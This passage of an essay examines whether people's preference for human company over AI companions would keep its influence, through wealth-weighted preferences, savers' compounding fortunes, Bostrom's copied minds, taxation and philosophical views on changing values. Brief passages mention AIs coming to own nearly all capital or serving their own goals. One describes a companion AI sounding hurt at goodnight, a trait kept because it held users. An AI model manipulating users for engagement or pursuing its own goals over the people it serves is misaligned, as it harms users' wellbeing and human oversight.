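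However, a law doesn't have to stop everyone to protect human company. In the earlier illustration of a tipping point, people kept choosing one another as long as enough others were available. A teenager determined to run an AI girlfriend on his own computer will manage it, but if most of his classmates don't bother, they can still be free to meet on Saturday.

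## Whose values would steer the future

Laws can protect human company only while the people who want it have a say in making those laws. They could lose that say without changing their minds if wealth passed to people who want other things. Economists can describe what a society wants by its wealth-weighted preferences, which count each person's preferences in proportion to their wealth.

### Why savers could end up owning most things

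Influence could pass to people who never feel they have enough capital. Trammell explained this to Patel by comparing two equally rich people, one who wants a human therapist and one who is happy with an AI. If both tire equally fast of what machines can make, they have the same reason to save, and neither overtakes the other. But someone who wants to explore the universe or enlarge their brain will still have uses for another robot when they own a million. That person gains more by waiting, so they save more and end up richer.

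Suppose Nora and Max inherit equal fortunes and both earn 7% a year. Nora spends 4% of her fortune each year, half of it on human services, so the fortune grows by 3%. Max spends 2% a year, all of it on machine-made goods, so his fortune grows by 5%. If their heirs carry on in the same way, their shares change as follows:

| Years | Max's side owns | Nora's side owns | Share of joint spending that goes to people |
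|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 72% | 28% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% | 11% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

In this example, the preferences of Nora's heirs have less and less effect on what the economy makes, even though their fortune grows to about 370 times its original size over 200 years. This happens without anyone coming to like people less.

Patel thinks some of today's richest people already behave like Max. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, and dancers for his wife's birthday, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its money to build data centres. Imas's evidence that billionaires buy handmade clothes therefore concerns only a small part of what they own.

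Great fortunes have existed for centuries without taking over the economy. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that this is because capital used to need workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. If robots can do everything hands can, extra capital stays useful and inherited fortunes can keep growing relative to everyone else's wealth. They therefore expect the people who inherit the earth to be those who start out rich, save a lot, take enough risk to grow their fortunes without going bankrupt, and stop their heirs from spending the money. They reject the idea that it will be people with large families.

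A blog post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes a rival forecast in which AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, so everyone earns the same return and keeps the same share of wealth forever. Nora and Max also earn the same return, but their shares would stay fixed only if they saved equally too.

Weighting people's preferences by wealth also changes nothing unless rich people want different things from everyone else. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Nobody has measured whether the richest 1% like human company as much as other people do, and someone who invests like Max can still be devoted to his friends.

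### What markets select for

Economists have studied which traders keep their wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, analysed economies with complete markets, where people can insure against anything that might happen. They found that a trader's survival depends entirely on patience and on the accuracy of the trader's beliefs. A related paper, Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), gives each trader a survival index:

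s = log β − I

Here β is the value a trader puts on consumption next year compared with the same consumption now, so a more patient trader has a higher β. I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and it is zero for someone who has the odds exactly right. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing.

Suppose traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. A trader with a β of 0.97 who knows the coin is fair has an index of −0.03. An equally patient trader who thinks it lands on heads 60% of the time has an index of −0.05. A trader who knows the odds but has a β of 0.95 has almost the same index, so the mistake about the coin hurts a trader's long-run prospects about as much as having a β that is 0.02 lower.

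The formula doesn't include a liking for human company. If Nora loved company but was as patient and well informed as Max, she would keep her share. She loses share because she spends sooner, and she may have good reason to. She can put off buying a yacht until she is richer, but she can't postpone a friend's fortieth birthday, and if her friends are mortal, she has limited time to enjoy their company.

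The theorem gives Trammell only limited support, because it assumes that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley warn that it may fail if output grows too fast, as many people expect to happen with AI. It may also fail when markets are incomplete, in which case tastes can affect who survives. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can insure against most of what might go wrong in a life.

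The AI researcher Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that selection in general will come to favour patience. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and one who wants to fill it with copies of themselves both have reason to gather resources first and use them later, so selection need not favour the selfish one. But preferences about one's own life gradually lose influence to preferences about the distant future, and most people's wish for company is a preference about their own lives.

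Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that patient people can also be badly mistaken about what is good. They may not have time to prevail, either, if a few people make the most important decisions soon and nobody can reverse them.

### Minds that never take an evening off

A love of company would be a greater handicap if time spent with others made people less competitive. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines a future in which people can copy their minds into computers, and the copies can duplicate themselves almost instantly. Copies that worked without a break would earn more than those that stopped to joke, dance or see friends, so they could afford to run more copies of themselves.

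In an example with invented numbers, a mind that only works leaves two copies of itself in each round, and one that spends a tenth of its earnings on friends leaves 1.8. If the two kinds start out equally common, the workers make up 89% of the population after 20 rounds and more than 99% after 50. If a round takes a week, 50 rounds take less than a year.

Bostrom doubts that fun would survive as a way to impress others, like a peacock's tail. Imas's argument about finding a mate relies on a similar need to impress. Bostrom argues that copied minds wouldn't need mates and could prove their qualities with less effort. A bank already learns more from a customer's accounts than from an expensive watch. Future minds could let an auditor inspect them, and they might then trust one another without socializing.

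Bostrom offers the scenario to weaken the assumption that evolution will go on producing things worth having, not as a prediction. It assumes that company only makes minds less productive, although people who have friends and time off often work better. But even minds that needed company to work well would keep only as much of it as made them more productive.

If companionship turned out to be a handicap, Bostrom thinks individuals could not save it by themselves. A million people might want friendship to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. A government could tax nonstop work and subsidise friendlier ways of living, but it would then fall behind governments that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a single worldwide authority with no outside rivals could keep such a policy going.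 It could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code.

### What could stop fortunes from growing

Imas gave Patel several reasons to doubt that savers will take over. One was that as capital piles up, each new data centre should earn less, so the rich will have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. Patel objected that rapid growth means high returns. Trammell answered that it might not. Someone's one robot could become 100 in a year, but if the price of a robot fell by 99% relative to a concert ticket, the owner could buy no more tickets than before.

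Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) makes a similar point about the labor share. As long as workers are worth paying at all, their share of income can fall to nothing only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on capital, after wear and tear, would have to stay above what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3–5% a year, no matter how much capital had already built up. Fast progress makes that harder because it quickly makes existing AI chips obsolete.

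Lower returns alone would not protect Nora's share of the wealth, though. If the return fell from 7% to 2% and neither side changed its spending habits, Max's fortune would stop growing while Nora's shrank by 2% a year, and Max's side would still own 88% after a century. Imas's reply works only if Max responds by spending more. A man who saves to buy things later might do that, but one who enjoys being richer than everyone else might not. Imas accepts Patel's conclusion for people who want wealth for its own sake, but thinks few people are like that.

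Death is a stronger check on savers' wealth. Rich industrialists gave money to build libraries, and their heirs often squandered the rest or invested it badly. In the example, Max's side would not get richer relative to Nora's if it lost about 44% of its fortune every 30 years. If people lived so long that fortunes were inherited only once a century, each loss would have to be 85% to have the same effect. Longer lives would therefore help savers, as would trusts that stop heirs from spending. Giving by living people doesn't yet reduce fortunes by a comparable amount. Forethought estimates that billionaires' philanthropy equals about 6% of what their wealth would earn at 5% a year.

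Imas also thinks that people pursue wealth partly to win the admiration of others, which would keep even the very rich interested in people. But they can win admiration without spending much on human services. Trammell notes that they can compete by owning sports teams or rocket companies, or by rising in the rankings of the world's richest people. Two billionaires who cared only about beating each other could put much of the economy into machines, and their interest in each other's opinion would create no work for nurses or baristas. When Patel suggested that a few such people would be enough to have this effect, Imas had no reply.

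Voters could weaken the link between saving and control. A yearly tax of about 1.9% on Max's fortune would slow its growth to match Nora's. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, and also consider making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth. They think that if governments permanently capped inequality, people with large families could end up with the most influence over the future after all. Economic Forces objects that as long as production needs workers, a tax on capital leaves them with less equipment and lower wages.

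Owners can also move their investments abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's money as the high-tax country in about a decade at a return of 5% a year, or within a year at a return of 100%. The country that attracted the most capital might soon be too powerful for others to punish.

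### Counting by heads, by wealth or by control of AI

If every person had an equal say, a population that mostly preferred human company would shape the long-term future. It could reserve some jobs for people and tax those who would rather build machines, and it would gain votes if high-fertility communities grew. But someone would have to decide who counts as a person. A single digital mind that doubled its number of copies every month would outnumber today's humans in under three years. If each copy had a vote, people who prefer human company could lose their majority before the next election.

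If influence followed wealth, people like Nora's heirs would more likely live in a small, protected region, though it could be a pleasant one. Forethought describes a possible bargain in which people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way, and people who want to maximize total happiness get all the other reachable galaxies. Both sides get most of what they want because they want different things. People who love company could make a similar bargain, since they need one another more than galaxies and Max's heirs would not be competing for their time.

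Their safety would depend on others respecting their property, and Bostrom doubts that people who spent part of their resources on friendship could hold off more ruthless competitors forever. Even if they kept a small part of the universe secure, Bostrom would consider the outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported far more good lives. Someone who wants as much friendship in the universe as possible would lose nearly all of it, but someone who wants good friends for himself and his grandchildren might disagree with Bostrom, since he loses little if machines fill distant galaxies.

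If influence followed control of AI systems, people might not gain any from being numerous or rich, because a government with AI soldiers and officials would not need its citizens' cooperation. Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they can cause destruction, even if nobody needs their work. One reader replied that engineered viruses threaten people more than they do a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have reason to want fewer people. The reader also expected AIs to end up owning nearly all capital, which is part of the wider worry about gradual disempowerment.

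People who love human company would then depend on the AIs' goals or their controllers' instructions. If the AIs carried out the wishes of the whole population, those people could still influence the long-run future. If the AIs served a few owners or their own goals, human company might survive on a small scale, because leaving one planet alone would mean giving up so little. But the people who relied on that favour could not enforce it.

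### Whether losing the preference would be a loss

How much this matters depends on whether people would lose anything if they stopped preferring one another. For some, the change would be a relief. A housebound widower who longs for visitors who never come is worse off than one who enjoys his evenings with an AI and no longer waits for visitors. De Freitas and colleagues found that even 15 minutes with a chatbot made people less lonely. It would be harsh to ask the widower to give up that comfort to protect a preference that only causes him pain.

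A defence of AI romance can begin in the same way. The user may be choosing between an AI and nobody, or between an AI and a husband who hits her, whereas critics tend to compare an AI partner with a good marriage. The user is also an adult, and no stranger has a right to her company. Distaste for AI romance could fade, as disapproval of interracial and same-sex marriage did, and come to look like the same kind of prejudice.

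That comparison is weaker than it seems. People who opposed those marriages were keeping apart two people who wanted each other. An AI partner, unless it is conscious, gets nothing from the relationship, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. These are reasons to think the user is missing something, but they don't justify stopping her.

The defence is also stronger when applied to one person than to a whole generation. Everyone could end up worse off by staying in with an AI, even though nobody had wronged anybody, as in the earlier tipping-point example.

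Someone could go further and argue that the wish for human company is older than the wish for AI company, but no better. Ancestors who wanted company left more descendants, whether or not company made them happy. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that AIs count as our descendants because they are inheriting so much of human culture, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge descendants who differ from them. If so, people and AIs who were content with each other might be one more generation with strange tastes. One reader replied that people care about particular humans and about what humans share, rather than about descendants in general. Another objected that stretching the word "descendants" to cover AIs gives no one a reason to care about them.

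People's approval of past changes in values doesn't show that those changes were good. Forethought notes that people today got their values from the same history they now judge to be progress, so it is unsurprising that they approve of it. People who preferred AI in 2126 would probably approve of their own history too. Winning out over other values doesn't make a value right either. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

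It is more useful to ask how someone's preferences changed. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who knew both. By that standard, a woman who has had both close friends and an AI companion, and prefers the AI, is a good judge of what suits her. The philosopher Jon Elster used Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, to warn that people can stop wanting things because they can't have them. A woman who stopped wanting friends because hers were always at home with their own AI companions is more like the fox.

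Product design gives her another reason to doubt her verdict. Suppose her companion sounds hurt whenever she says goodnight, and the company kept that behaviour because it made users stay. She could ask whether she would still welcome her growing attachment if she knew this. Many users probably would not. Parents and friends also influence what people want, sometimes selfishly, but a company can try thousands of versions on millions of users and keep whichever one they use longest, whether or not it does them good.

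The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people care about so deeply that they can't know beforehand whether they will be glad of them. Giving up friends for an AI might be like that, so even a well-informed person may be unable to judge it in advance. A woman might dread the change at thirty and be grateful for it at fifty, and it isn't obvious which of her opinions should count.

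When the two opinions conflict, there is a good case for favouring changes that people can undo. Someone who grew up with friends can still choose an AI at thirty, but someone who has rarely talked to anything but an AI may find it much harder to make human friends then, because friendship takes practice and other people have to want it too. This is a stronger argument for protecting children's friendships than for keeping AI partners away from adults.
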